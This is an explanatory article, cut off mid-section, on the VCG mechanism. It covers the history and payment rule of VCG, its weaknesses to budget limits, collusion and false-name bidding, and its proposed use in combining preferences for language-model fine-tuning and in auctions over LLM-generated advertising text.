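# The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in AI preference aggregation and multi-agent systems

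## How to compute VCG payments, and how budgets and collusion defeat them

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a rule for making a group decision when only the participants know how much each outcome is worth to them. Every participant reports a value for every outcome. The mechanism then chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and sets payments that make honest reporting each participant's best strategy. Economists developed it between 1961 and the mid-1970s for auctions and for decisions about public goods, such as flood barriers, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. Computer scientists have since proposed using it to combine people's preferences when training an AI model, to auction influence over the text a language model writes, and to allocate computing power and tasks among AI agents.

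Without such payments, people have reason to misreport. If a town charges residents for a park in proportion to how much they say they want it, few will say they want it. If it charges everyone the same, residents who want the park will exaggerate how much. Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 set out the conditions for supplying public goods efficiently, thought the problem was fundamental because any one person could "hope to snatch some selfish benefit" by answering dishonestly. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace how three economists found a way around it.

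William Vickrey described the second-price auction in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the top bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so bidding above their true value risks winning at a loss, and bidding below it risks losing an item they could have bought for less than that value.

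Edward Clarke applied the idea to public goods in 1971. He was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago and, as he recalls in *Geoism and the Practice of Public Economics* (Clarke 1997), had spent hours trying to work out how to share the costs of cleaning up Lake Michigan. Under his scheme, a person pays only if they are pivotal, meaning that their report changes the group's decision, and they pay the net loss that the change causes everyone else. In 1973, Theodore Groves rigorously analyzed a similar procedure for dividing resources within an organization. He later described a family of payment rules with the same incentive, including Clarke's. Neither Clarke nor Groves knew of the other's work, or of Vickrey's.

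### The payment rule

The procedure has four steps.

1. Ask every participant for a value, in money, for each possible outcome.
2. Add up the reports for each outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total.
3. For each participant in turn, ignore that participant's report and find the highest total the others could have reached.
4. Charge the participant the total from step 3 minus the others' total at the outcome actually chosen.

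The charge in step 4 is the Clarke payment. To write it as a formula, let x be the chosen outcome, vᵢ(a) participant i's true value for an outcome a, and R₋ᵢ(a) the sum of the values that everyone except i reports for a. Then i pays

pᵢ = maxₐ R₋ᵢ(a) − R₋ᵢ(x)

and ends up with

vᵢ(x) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x)] − maxₐ R₋ᵢ(a).

Participant i can do no better than to report honestly. The last term depends only on other people's reports, so i can influence only the bracket, through the choice of x. The mechanism chooses x to maximize i's *reported* value plus R₋ᵢ(x). If i reports honestly, that sum is the bracket itself, so the mechanism makes the bracket as large as possible. This holds whatever the others report, honest or not. Economists call a mechanism with this property truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). When everyone reports honestly, the chosen outcome also maximizes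 social welfare, the sum of all participants' values.

The proof still holds if maxₐ R₋ᵢ(a) is replaced with any other quantity that i's report cannot affect, which is how Groves's family of mechanisms arises. Setting that quantity to zero would pay each participant the others' entire total, which leads to severe deficits. Clarke's version avoids this because, in a choice between two policies, nobody receives a subsidy and nobody pays more than they offered.

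VCG relies on the assumption that a participant's wellbeing is the value of the outcome, in money, minus the payment, or vᵢ(x) − pᵢ. Economists call this quasilinear utility. It implies that a participant's willingness to pay does not depend on how rich they are or what they have already spent. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give a case where this fails. A voter would pay $22 to move from option C to option B, and $32 to move from B to A, but only $50 to move from C to A, because paying the first $22 leaves the voter poorer. No single list of values expresses those preferences, so the voter has to approximate.

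A hard spending limit is a more serious problem. In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) recalls advising a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance a bid of only $65 million, and cites a proof that VCG no longer guarantees truthful bidding under such limits. It is also unclear whether quasilinear utility suits human values at all, which is especially important when the decision is about how to train a model.

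### A public project, worked through

Suppose three neighbours must decide whether to build something together. Minus each neighbour's share of the cost, the project is worth +40 to A, −10 to B and −15 to C. Doing nothing is worth zero to everyone. The total for building is +15, so the mechanism chooses to build.

| | Value of the project | Others' best total, ignoring this report | Others' total at the chosen outcome | Clarke payment | Left with |
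|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | 0 (do not build) | −25 | 25 | +15 |
| B | −10 | 25 (build) | 25 | 0 | −10 |
| C | −15 | 30 (build) | 30 | 0 | −15 |

Only A is pivotal. Without A's report, the group would not build, and B and C would together be better off by 25, so A pays 25.

B and C end up worse off and get no compensation. The mechanism is still individually rational in one sense, because no honest participant does worse than by abstaining. The project would have gone ahead even if B had abstained. But B would have preferred that nobody had proposed it. Tideman and Tullock acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a proposal to tear down one person's house for a park, and suggest constitutional limits on what a group may vote on. Compensating losers through the mechanism would not work, because anyone who expected to lose would then overstate the loss.

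B cannot gain by misreporting alone. If B reports −100, the total falls to −75 and the project fails, but B is now pivotal and pays 25 to avoid a loss of 10. If B and C both report −100, the project also fails, but neither is pivotal, because the other's report would block it anyway. They therefore overturn the efficient decision without paying anything.

Their agreement is risky for B, because C could secretly go back to reporting −15, lose nothing, and leave B to pay 25. How much this deters collusion depends on how far the colluders trust each other. Tideman and Tullock calculated that, when a group is choosing how much of a public good to buy, each member's gain from a coalition grows with the square of the number of other members. They still suspected that the process was less vulnerable to coalitions than most voting methods.

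### Why the group cannot simply keep the money

B and C have an obvious claim to A's payment of 25, so suppose they split it equally. Because A pays the sum of the losses they report, each can now gain by exaggerating. If B reports −24 instead of −10, the total is still positive (40 − 24 − 15 = 1), A pays 39, and B collects 19.50 instead of 12.50. C can do the same by reporting −29. If both do, the total turns negative and the group loses a project worth 15 to it. Tideman and Tullock concluded that the money "must be wasted or given to nonvoters", or perhaps that pairs of communities could swap their collections.

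Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that every mechanism that is both truthful and certain to choose the efficient outcome belongs to the Groves family. Mark Walker showed in 1980 that no such mechanism can guarantee budget balance, meaning that payments sum to zero. A designer who insists on truthfulness and efficiency must therefore accept that money will sometimes leave the group or have to be added to it.

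Some of the money can be refunded without harming incentives, so long as a recipient's own report cannot affect their refund. Several redistribution mechanisms use this principle. Martin Bailey proposed in 1997 that each of N participants receive (N−2)/(N−1)² of the surplus the group would have collected in that participant's absence. With three neighbours the fraction is a quarter. Without B, A would have paid 15, so B receives 3.75; without C, A would have paid 10, so C receives 2.50; without A, nobody would have paid, so A receives nothing. The refunds return 6.25 of the 25. The formula can also refund more than the group collects. Had B valued the project at +20, nobody would have been pivotal and the group would have collected nothing, yet A and B would each have been due 3.75. Tideman and Plassmann expect any such deficit to be exceedingly small, which is plausible in a large electorate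 but not among three people.

Ruggiero Cavallo's 2006 rule never runs a deficit. For each participant i, it computes the lowest surplus that any report by i could have produced, and pays i 1/n of that amount, where n is the number of participants. If ten bidders compete for a single item and the top three bids are 10, 8 and 6, the winner pays 8. The top two bidders each get back 0.60 and the other eight each get 0.80, for a total of 7.60, or 95% of the payment. In a single-item auction with n bidders, the rule always returns at least (n−2)/n of the payment, which is 80% with ten. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer later found the rule with the best possible guarantee for auctions of identical items in which each bidder wants one. For a single item, it returns at least 98% with ten bidders, but with three it guarantees only a third, the same as Cavallo's.

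These good results depend on knowing something about the values in advance, such as that nobody in an auction has a negative value for the item. Any of the three neighbours might have been for or against their project, and each could have submitted a report that left no surplus, so Cavallo's rule returns nothing there.

Having many voters also reduces the problem. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all US citizens voted on the annual federal budget by this method, the Clarke payments would total about $2,000. They thought it sensible to waste the money, and noted that with more than a hundred or so voters, even dividing it equally would distort incentives very little.

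A designer can also balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of truthfulness. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, showed in 1979 how to do this by charging each person the *expected* loss that their report causes others. Each charge then depends only on that person's report, so the others can share it. But honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too, and the designer must know what participants believe about one another.

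Trade between a buyer and a seller is harder still, because the mechanism pays out more than it takes in. Suppose a seller values an item at 6 and a buyer values it at 10. The buyer's Clarke payment is 6, the value the seller gives up. The seller's is −10, meaning the seller receives 10, because without the seller the buyer would have had nothing. An outsider must supply the difference of 4. Vickrey noticed this in 1961 and called it the basic drawback of the scheme. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when it is uncertain whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade, leave both sides willing to take part and do without a subsidy. This holds even if the mechanism requires honesty only in equilibrium, as Arrow's does.

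### False names, shills and low revenue

B and C had to collude to cheat the mechanism, but in a combinatorial auction, where participants bid on bundles of items, one bidder can sometimes cheat alone. Suppose two items are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 12. Bidder 2 values each item at 5, and so the pair at 10. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 10.

If bidder 2 instead registers under two names, each bidding 10 for one item, the two bids total 20 and beat bidder 1's 12. Without the first name's bid, the others' best total is 12. At the chosen outcome their total is 10, so the first name pays the difference, 2. The second name also pays 2. Bidder 2 gets items worth 10 for 4 in total, the seller's revenue falls from 10 to 4, and the items go to the bidder who values them less. If each name had bid 12, bidder 2 would have paid nothing. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko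 Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara identified this trick around 2000 and called it false-name bidding. The proof of truthfulness still holds, but it assumes a fixed list of participants who each file one report.

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) treats false names as one example of a wider weakness. In its main example, a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for one alone, while bidders 2 and 3 will each pay $2 billion for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 win and pay nothing, because removing either one's bid would leave the others' best total at $2 billion, the same as they already get. Without bidder 3, the government would have collected $2 billion, so revenue can fall when competition increases. Losing bidders can also collude. If bidders 2 and 3 valued a licence at only $0.5 billion each, they should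 lose, but if both bid $2 billion, they win and pay nothing.

Ausubel and Milgrom consider low revenue a decisive reason not to use VCG for most practical sales. They also find that if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, so that nobody needs one item to make use of another, bidders cannot profit from using false names, losing bidders cannot profit by colluding, and extra bidders never reduce revenue. If bidder 1 had valued the licences at $1 billion each, the government would have received $2 billion. But if even one bidder needs a package, all of these problems can return for some valuations by the other bidders.

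Even when the items are substitutes, VCG is vulnerable to a ring of bidders that includes the winner. In Rothkopf's example, two bidders value an item at $100 and $90, and the first bribes the second to stop bidding at $10. In a second-price auction the first still bids $100, so the second gains nothing by breaking the deal. If winners paid their own bids, the first would have to bid about $10 to benefit from the deal, and the second could take the item for $11, which makes such rings less stable. Sellers can also cheat by submitting fake bids, which is known as shill bidding. If the two highest bids are $15 and $10, a fake bid of $14 earns the seller $4 more.

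### What became of the Clarke tax

In public decisions the Clarke payment is called the Clarke tax. Gordon Tullock, who edited the journal *Public Choice*, accepted Clarke's 1971 paper without understanding it because he thought it would be important if it was right, as Tideman (2013) reports in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process*. Clarke's adviser at Chicago, George Stigler, was unconvinced and rejected the dissertation. According to an obituary from the Cato Institute, Clarke received the doctorate only in 1978. Tideman and Tullock attributed the early neglect partly to Clarke's difficult prose and partly to the idea itself, which ran against the intuition of almost any welfare economist. These reasons may account for the first few years, but they do not explain why Clarke was still presenting the theory's use in government as a set of proposals in 1997,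 when the theory was famous.

*An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman, 1983) reports on groups of 10 to 60 people who made decisions using Clarke taxes. They found the process somewhat slow but not otherwise difficult. Many liked being able to register how strongly they felt, while others strongly resisted the departure from one person, one vote. The results differed from majority rule in about a tenth of cases. Those changes were worth 2.25% of the net benefit of deciding efficiently, while the taxes came to 3.04%. If a group threw the tax money away, the procedure would therefore cost more than it gained over majority rule, though the taxes would shrink in relative terms as groups grew.

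Laboratory results are less encouraging. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, found that untruthful reports caused much larger losses than they had expected, and could not say why. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggest that subjects struggle to see that honesty is the only strategy that is always best, because in any given situation some other reports do equally well. In both experiments, subjects reported truthfully less than half the time. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports that when subjects knew one another's payoffs, voluntary contributions produced a larger surplus than the Clarke tax.

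Second-price auctions, the single-item case of VCG, have also caused political embarrassment, though there is no such record for public decisions. When New Zealand sold spectrum this way, Rothkopf notes, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. As of 2007, Rothkopf knew of no general VCG process in real commerce. Facebook has since used a VCG auction to sell advertising.

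The other explanations are mostly conjecture. Tideman and Tullock pointed out that voters in a large electorate are so unlikely to be pivotal that they have almost no reason to take part, let alone to work out what an outcome is worth to them. They also foresaw that coalitions would cause trouble and that people would fear confiscation. These are good reasons for a government to hesitate, but they come from theorists, and most of them apply to majority voting too. Rothkopf adds the burden of valuing every combination of items, the difficulty of computing the best outcome and the reluctance of businesses to reveal what they would really pay. He allowed that some of his thirteen problems might not apply to computerized bidding agents, if people could program the agents to avoid them.

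## Using VCG payments to combine preferences when training a model

Developers usually fit a language model to human preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a function that scores responses. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Combining everyone's choices in a single reward model obscures any disagreement among the people who gave feedback, so a developer may instead build a reward model for each group and train on the sum of their scores. Training then becomes a group decision whose outcome is the finished model.

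Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt VCG to this decision. They imagine a provider that trains one model for several departments of a company, or several hospitals in a city. Each group i reports a reward model and its number of members, wᵢ. A member's value for a model θ, written vᵢ(θ), is the average score of the responses that the model generates. The provider looks for the model that maximizes

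Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(θ) − D(θ),

where D is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Scores cannot be negative, and each group's highest score is 1 (in another version, its scores sum to 1), so a group cannot gain influence by multiplying all its scores.

### Why groups exaggerate, and what to charge them

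Without charges, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can always gain by misreporting if it prefers some responses to others and gives even its least favourite a score above zero. If it reports a lower score for that response, training shifts probability towards responses it likes better. A group whose lowest score is already zero cannot do this, but with smooth penalties it can still gain whenever a small change to one of its reported scores would change how much it truly values the trained model, which is nearly always the case.

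The remedy is a Clarke payment that treats the divergence penalty as one of the others' interests. Let S₋ᵢ(θ) be the other groups' total value for θ minus D(θ), and let θ* be the model that the provider actually trains. Group i pays

pᵢ = max_θ S₋ᵢ(θ) − S₋ᵢ(θ*).

The earlier proof of truthfulness carries over, because the penalty does not depend on anyone's report.

Suppose a model can give only two responses, x and y, and initially gives each half the time. There are two groups of one member each, and the KL divergence has a weight of 1. Group 1 scores x at 1 and y at 0.5, and group 2 scores x at 0.2 and y at 1. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by e raised to its total score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The total is 1.2 for x and 1.5 for y, so x ends up with probability 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 0.426.

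| Group 1 reports | Probability of x | Group 1's true value | Payment | Left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), honestly | 0.426 | 0.713 | 0.030 | 0.683 |
| (1, 0) | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.123 | 0.652 |

If the provider trained for group 2 alone, group 2's value minus the penalty would be 0.678. With group 1's honest report it is 0.648, so group 1 pays the difference of 0.030. With the exaggerated report it is 0.555, and the payment rises to 0.123. Exaggerating leaves group 1 worse off by 0.031 overall, the same amount by which it lowers the provider's objective.

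The payments that encourage honest reporting are large in this example. Group 2 pays 0.079 and is left with 0.580. If the provider had kept the starting model and charged nothing, group 1 would have had 0.750 and group 2 0.600. Training improves the objective by only 0.011, while the provider collects 0.109. Sun and colleagues prove that their mechanism is individually rational, but they compare taking part with getting nothing, not with keeping the starting model.

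The provider has little room to charge less. Sun and colleagues show that, for KL divergence and some other penalties, any other truthful payment rule differs from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect. If the provider never pays a group, it must charge at least the Clarke payment. If it also guarantees that no honest group pays more than the outcome is worth to it, then for some reports by the other groups it can charge at most negligibly more than the Clarke payment.

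### Noise, computing costs and the experiment

In practice, the scores used in training will differ somewhat from the groups' true scores. If the error is at most ε for any response, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. In the example, group 1 would gain 0.062 by exaggerating if there were no charges, and the bound reaches 0.062 when ε is 0.031. The bound also assumes that training finds the best model for the scores it uses, but real training only finds an approximation.

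Computing the payments is a larger practical problem. Group i's payment requires a model trained without that group, so n groups require n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- **Reuse saved versions.** The provider searches only among the intermediate models from the main run. This requires no extra training and never produces a negative charge, but group i's report influenced those models, so the guarantee of truthfulness is lost.
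- **Stop early.** The provider trains without each group, but only briefly. This preserves truthfulness, because group i cannot affect that run. However, the main model may serve the others better than the half-trained one does, in which case the provider owes group i money.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. In one task, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other wanted a humorous one. In the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. A group could misreport by inflating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's scores from its own. To avoid retraining for every report, the researchers trained one model on each reward model, blended the two in various proportions and had the mechanism choose from this finite set.

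Both kinds of misreport gave the group a model it valued more, but the charges made honesty the better choice in every case. The gain from exaggerating is a finding about language models, while the effect of the charges is a weaker test because the proof guarantees it whenever the provider chooses the best model from a fixed set and computes the charges over the same set. The groups were also simulated, whereas human subjects in the Clarke tax experiments often misreported even though honesty was their best strategy.

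### Starting from people's answers

Sun and colleagues assume that each group can provide a complete reward model. The earlier *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the charges to annotators' opinions instead. Each annotator divides 100% among the possible answers to a question, according to how much they like each one. The developer picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from the individual ones, and charges each annotator for the extra distance they impose on the others.

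Park and colleagues show why annotators might otherwise lie. Suppose the developer takes the lowest share that anyone gives each answer and rescales these shares to total 100%. If one annotator favours the first answer 60 to 40 and all the others favour the second 80 to 20, honest reports give 33 to 67. By claiming to favour the first answer 87 to 13, the first annotator can move the result to 60 to 40, their true preference.

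These charges take much less computation, because each requires a small optimization rather than a training run. To allow this, Park and colleagues assume that annotators care about the combined opinion on each question, not about the resulting model, and that an annotator's dissatisfaction matches the distance measure in the mechanism. Their experiments concern personalized reward models and ways of combining rewards, and do not test the charges.

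In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) ask people only which of two options they prefer. Their planner chooses informative pairs, estimates each person's costs from K answers and computes VCG payments from the estimates. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. The researchers tested this by simulating households that adjust their heating and cooling to help balance an electricity grid, not by training a language model. After 1,000 questions, the largest gain they found from misreporting was 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the planner paid people their estimated costs.

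People find it easier to compare options than to put a price on them, but comparisons contain less information. Landolt and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person is more likely to choose the better option when the difference in value is larger. Someone who answers consistently may therefore have a strong preference, or a weak one and be careful. To convert answers into money, the planner must know how random each person's choices are, and Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows this.

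### Which training objectives can be made truthful

Some developers may not want to maximize the sum of the groups' values. A max-min objective maximizes the value of the worst-off group, and Nash welfare multiplies the groups' values, which also favours groups with low values. The payments of Sun and colleagues do not work for either, because they rely on separating one group's contribution from the rest of the total.

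Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that this limitation is quite general. As *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) sets out, his theorem applies to quasilinear participants when there are at least three outcomes, any participant can place any value on any outcome, the rule involves no chance and every outcome is possible. Under those conditions, a truthful mechanism must choose the outcome a that maximizes

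Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ(a) + κ(a),

where the weights λᵢ are not negative and at least one is positive, and κ(a) is a fixed bonus for each outcome. Such a rule is called an affine maximizer. The objective of Sun and colleagues is one, with group sizes as the weights and the divergence penalty as a negative bonus. With only two outcomes the theorem fails, as Marchant and Mishra note in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*.

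Roberts' theorem would rule out max-min and Nash welfare if groups could place any value on any model, but reward models restrict these values. Their scores share a common scale, and a group's value for a model is an average of its scores for responses, so its values for different models are linked. Dobzinski and Nisan offered a new proof of the theorem in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, partly in the hope that it would help extend the result to restricted settings.

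In such settings, suitable payments exist exactly when the rule satisfies cyclic monotonicity, as An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. In the simplest case, this means that if a group changes its report and this moves the provider from model A to model B, the group's new scores must favour B over A at least as strongly as its old ones did.

The two-response example shows how much the common scale matters. Suppose the provider maximizes the value of the worse-off group, with no divergence penalty. With honest reports, x gets a probability of 0.385. If we drop the common scale and replace group 1 with a group that scores the responses at (0.65, 0.2), the probability of x rises to 0.64, although the new group has a weaker preference for x over y. No payment can make both kinds of group honest, because any charge high enough to stop the first from imitating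 the second would also make the second misreport. If every group's top score must be 1, the model gives x more often the more strongly a group prefers it, and payments can make groups report honestly. The same is true of Nash welfare.

Real models choose among an enormous number of responses. Sun and colleagues call the condition complex to check and leave open whether either objective meets it in that setting. A developer who wants a max-min model therefore cannot rely on VCG, but Roberts' theorem does not show that the goal is impossible.

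### Whether money can measure human values

VCG adds up what people would pay, which depends on their wealth. If a rich group and a poor group feel equally strongly about how a model should discuss religion, the rich group will offer more and have more influence over the result. Dropping the assumption of quasilinear utility does not necessarily help. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* extends Roberts' theorem to a class of participants whose utilities are not quasilinear. It finds that truthful mechanisms that never subsidize anyone or leave honest participants worse off must still maximize a weighted sum of willingness to pay.

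Putting every group's scores on a common scale discards differences in how strongly groups care. A group that a bad answer could seriously harm has the same maximum score as one that merely dislikes the model's tone. Wealth can still affect the result, because groups also report their size. A single person who would pay as much as ten ordinary members does best to claim to be ten people. The truthfulness proof excludes this case by assuming that every member's score converts into money at the same rate. A provider could check the number of members, but then a small group with a great deal at stake would have no way to express that.

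The mechanism also ignores the preferences of anyone who does not report them. Hospitals might agree on a model that suits their staff at their patients' expense, and no hospital would pay for that harm. The affine maximizer form allows the provider to add a bonus for models that serve patients well, but the provider would then be deciding what patients want.

Another difficulty is that RLHF annotators expect to be paid, not charged. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing systems impose no such costs, and suggest that a government could collect them as taxes or a company could use negative payments. A developer could also pay a fixed wage and deduct the Clarke payment from it without changing the incentives. However, VCG elicits how much an outcome is worth to the annotator, while a developer often wants the annotator's judgment of which answer is better. An annotator with no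 personal stake in the model would do best to give every response the same score and keep the full wage.

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) pays participants, but its auction buys responses from language models to use as training data, and people do not report what they value. It pays the two best suppliers based on the quality level the second-best declares, so the second-best can raise its own price, which a true second-price auction prevents.

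Sun and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. Their groups are organizations that share core values, differ somewhat in focus and already have to divide a training bill. Departments routinely price what they need, and head office can adjust their budgets if some can't afford to compete. But the Clarke payments don't depend on the cost of computing, so they may raise more or less than the bill. The provider can cover a shortfall with a fixed fee without giving groups a reason to misreport their preferences, but the fee may drive some groups away. No AI developer is known to have used VCG payments in training.

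### Doing without payments

Removing payments severely limits the choice of truthful rules. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only truthful voting rule that doesn't involve chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always decides. Researchers usually call a truthful rule without payments strategyproof.

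*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) applies this result to training. It proves that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare in the worst case. Such a method must either follow one annotator's preferences, which all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may be nearly worthless to everyone. Methods that aren't strategyproof can do even worse. In one existing method that maximizes estimated welfare, a single annotator can ruin the result by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about.

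Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and propose using medians instead. They estimate how much each annotator cares about each feature of a response, allow for uncertainty in the estimates and take the median for each feature. An annotator who is already above the median for a feature cannot raise it by exaggerating. The method is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions about which combinations of features a model can produce. Under the same assumptions, its results approach the best possible as the number of annotators grows, provided the number of answers from each grows fast enough.

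*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that count only which response each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. In voting by issues, people in effect vote on every choice the model will face, and extra votes for a response can never make it less likely. One special case is random dictatorship, which picks a person by lottery and follows their preference. The developer does not need to hold the lottery, because a single model can vary its responses to match the average result exactly or as closely as desired. The usual theorem does not apply to these rules because they may use chance and because the researchers assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

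In the earlier example, an equal lottery between x and y would leave both groups better off than they were after making their VCG payments.

Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers without recording who gave them, is close to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it becomes one if annotators always choose the response they prefer, each annotator has the same share of the answers to every question, and the training questions match those the model will face. When annotators' choices are noisier, an annotator can gain influence by answering more consistently than their true preferences warrant.

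Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. If nine people slightly prefer an answer that would badly hurt a tenth, the lottery chooses it nine times out of ten, whereas VCG would let the tenth person pay to prevent it, if they could afford to. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit, but they found only limited losses in data on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had judged language model responses would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

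## Auctioning influence over the text a language model writes

Advertisers are easier to charge than annotators because they already pay for influence and routinely estimate what a customer's attention is worth in money. Several of the objections to VCG payments in training therefore matter less when a company sells advertising in the text that a trained model writes. The outcome is the harder problem, because these advertisers compete over the wording of an answer, which could take an astronomical number of forms, whereas a traditional advertising auction fills a fixed slot on a page.

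### Bidding for the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues hold an auction at every step to produce joint advertisements, such as one sentence that promotes both an airline and a resort in Hawaii.

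1. Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the text it would like, and a single bid.
2. The auctioneer asks every model for its next-token probabilities.
3. The auctioneer blends these probabilities, giving more weight to higher bidders.
4. It draws a token from the blend, charges the advertisers and moves on to the next token.

The auctioneer needs to know which blends an advertiser prefers. Suppose an advertiser's model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A blend of (0.5, 0.5) is closer to this target than (0.8, 0.2), but the second gives a higher probability to the token the advertiser likes more. Dütting and colleagues make no assumption about which of these the advertiser prefers. They assume only that it prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both miss the target in the same direction and the first misses by less. An advertiser has robust preferences if it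 prefers one blend to another whenever, for every token, the first is at least as close to the target and on the same side of it.

A blending rule is monotone if raising a bid never gives the advertiser a blend that is worse in this sense. Linear blending, which averages the probabilities weighted by the bids, is monotone because raising one bid moves each token's probability towards that advertiser's target without passing it.

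Log-linear blending averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result. It resembles training one model on a weighted average of the advertisers' reward functions, but it is not monotone. Suppose advertiser 1 wants probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for three tokens and advertiser 2 wants (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). With equal bids, the log-linear blend is (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). If advertiser 1 raises its bid from zero to match advertiser 2's, the first token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.556, although both advertisers wanted 0.5.

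The payment rule relies on stable sampling. For any given random draw, an advertiser's bid can switch the outcome only once, from a token that the blend would otherwise overuse to one it would underuse. An advertiser that causes the switch pays the critical bid, which is the bid at which the switch happens. Otherwise it pays nothing.

Suppose there are two possible tokens. Bidder 1 wants their probabilities to be (0.8, 0.2), bidder 2 wants (0.2, 0.8), and both bid 1, so the linear blend is (0.5, 0.5). The auctioneer draws a number r between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if r is below that token's blended probability.

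| Draw | Token | Bidder 1 pays |
|---|---|---|
| r below 0.2 | First, even if bidder 1 had bid zero | 0 |
| r from 0.2 to 0.5 | First, because of bidder 1's bid | (r − 0.2)/(0.8 − r) |
| r above 0.5 | Second | 0 |

At r = 0.35, for example, bidder 1 pays 1/3. Averaged over all draws, the payment is 0.6 ln 2 − 0.3, or about 0.116 per token. In the full version of the paper, the general payment formula (Proposition 3.13) has the wrong sign, which would mean that the auctioneer pays bidder 1. The line before the end of the proof has the correct sign.

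This is an analogue of the second-price auction rather than of VCG. Bidder 1 pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same token, not the loss it causes bidder 2, and neither bidder reports how much it values any text. If an advertiser gains a fixed amount for each unit of probability that moves in its favor, its best strategy is to bid that amount. For other robust preferences, the weaker guarantee is that a higher bid gets a better blend and costs more.

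Dütting and colleagues thought it unrealistic to ask advertisers for full valuations. An advertiser would have to put a value on every possible distribution over tokens, which is harder than producing a single preferred distribution, as language models learn to do.

They also assume the advertisers' models are known, arguing that an advertiser could not plausibly distort its model's probabilities to get better text. But distortion is easy in the two-token example. If bidder 1 submits a model that always picks the first token, that token's probability rises to 0.6 and bidder 1 pays 0.155. With its true model, it would have to bid 2 and pay 0.259 to reach 0.6. Distorting a model to influence a whole paragraph would be harder, but the auction does nothing to discourage it.

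Dütting and colleagues tried both blending rules on a version of Google's Bard, using prompts to make one model play two advertisers. For an airline and a resort, linear blending produced text that mentioned both when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. Log-linear blending did so only at 45% and 50%. When the advertisers were rivals, "Beta Resort" and "Gamma Hotel", linear blending at nearly equal bids produced text advertising a nonexistent "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel".

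### Choosing among whole replies

Another drawback of selling one token at a time is that an airline might pay for every word of "for the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next word. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) raise this problem in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* and propose MOSAIC, an auction for complete replies. Its objective, which has the same form as the one for training on several reward models, is the advertisers' total value for the reply minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model that serves the user.

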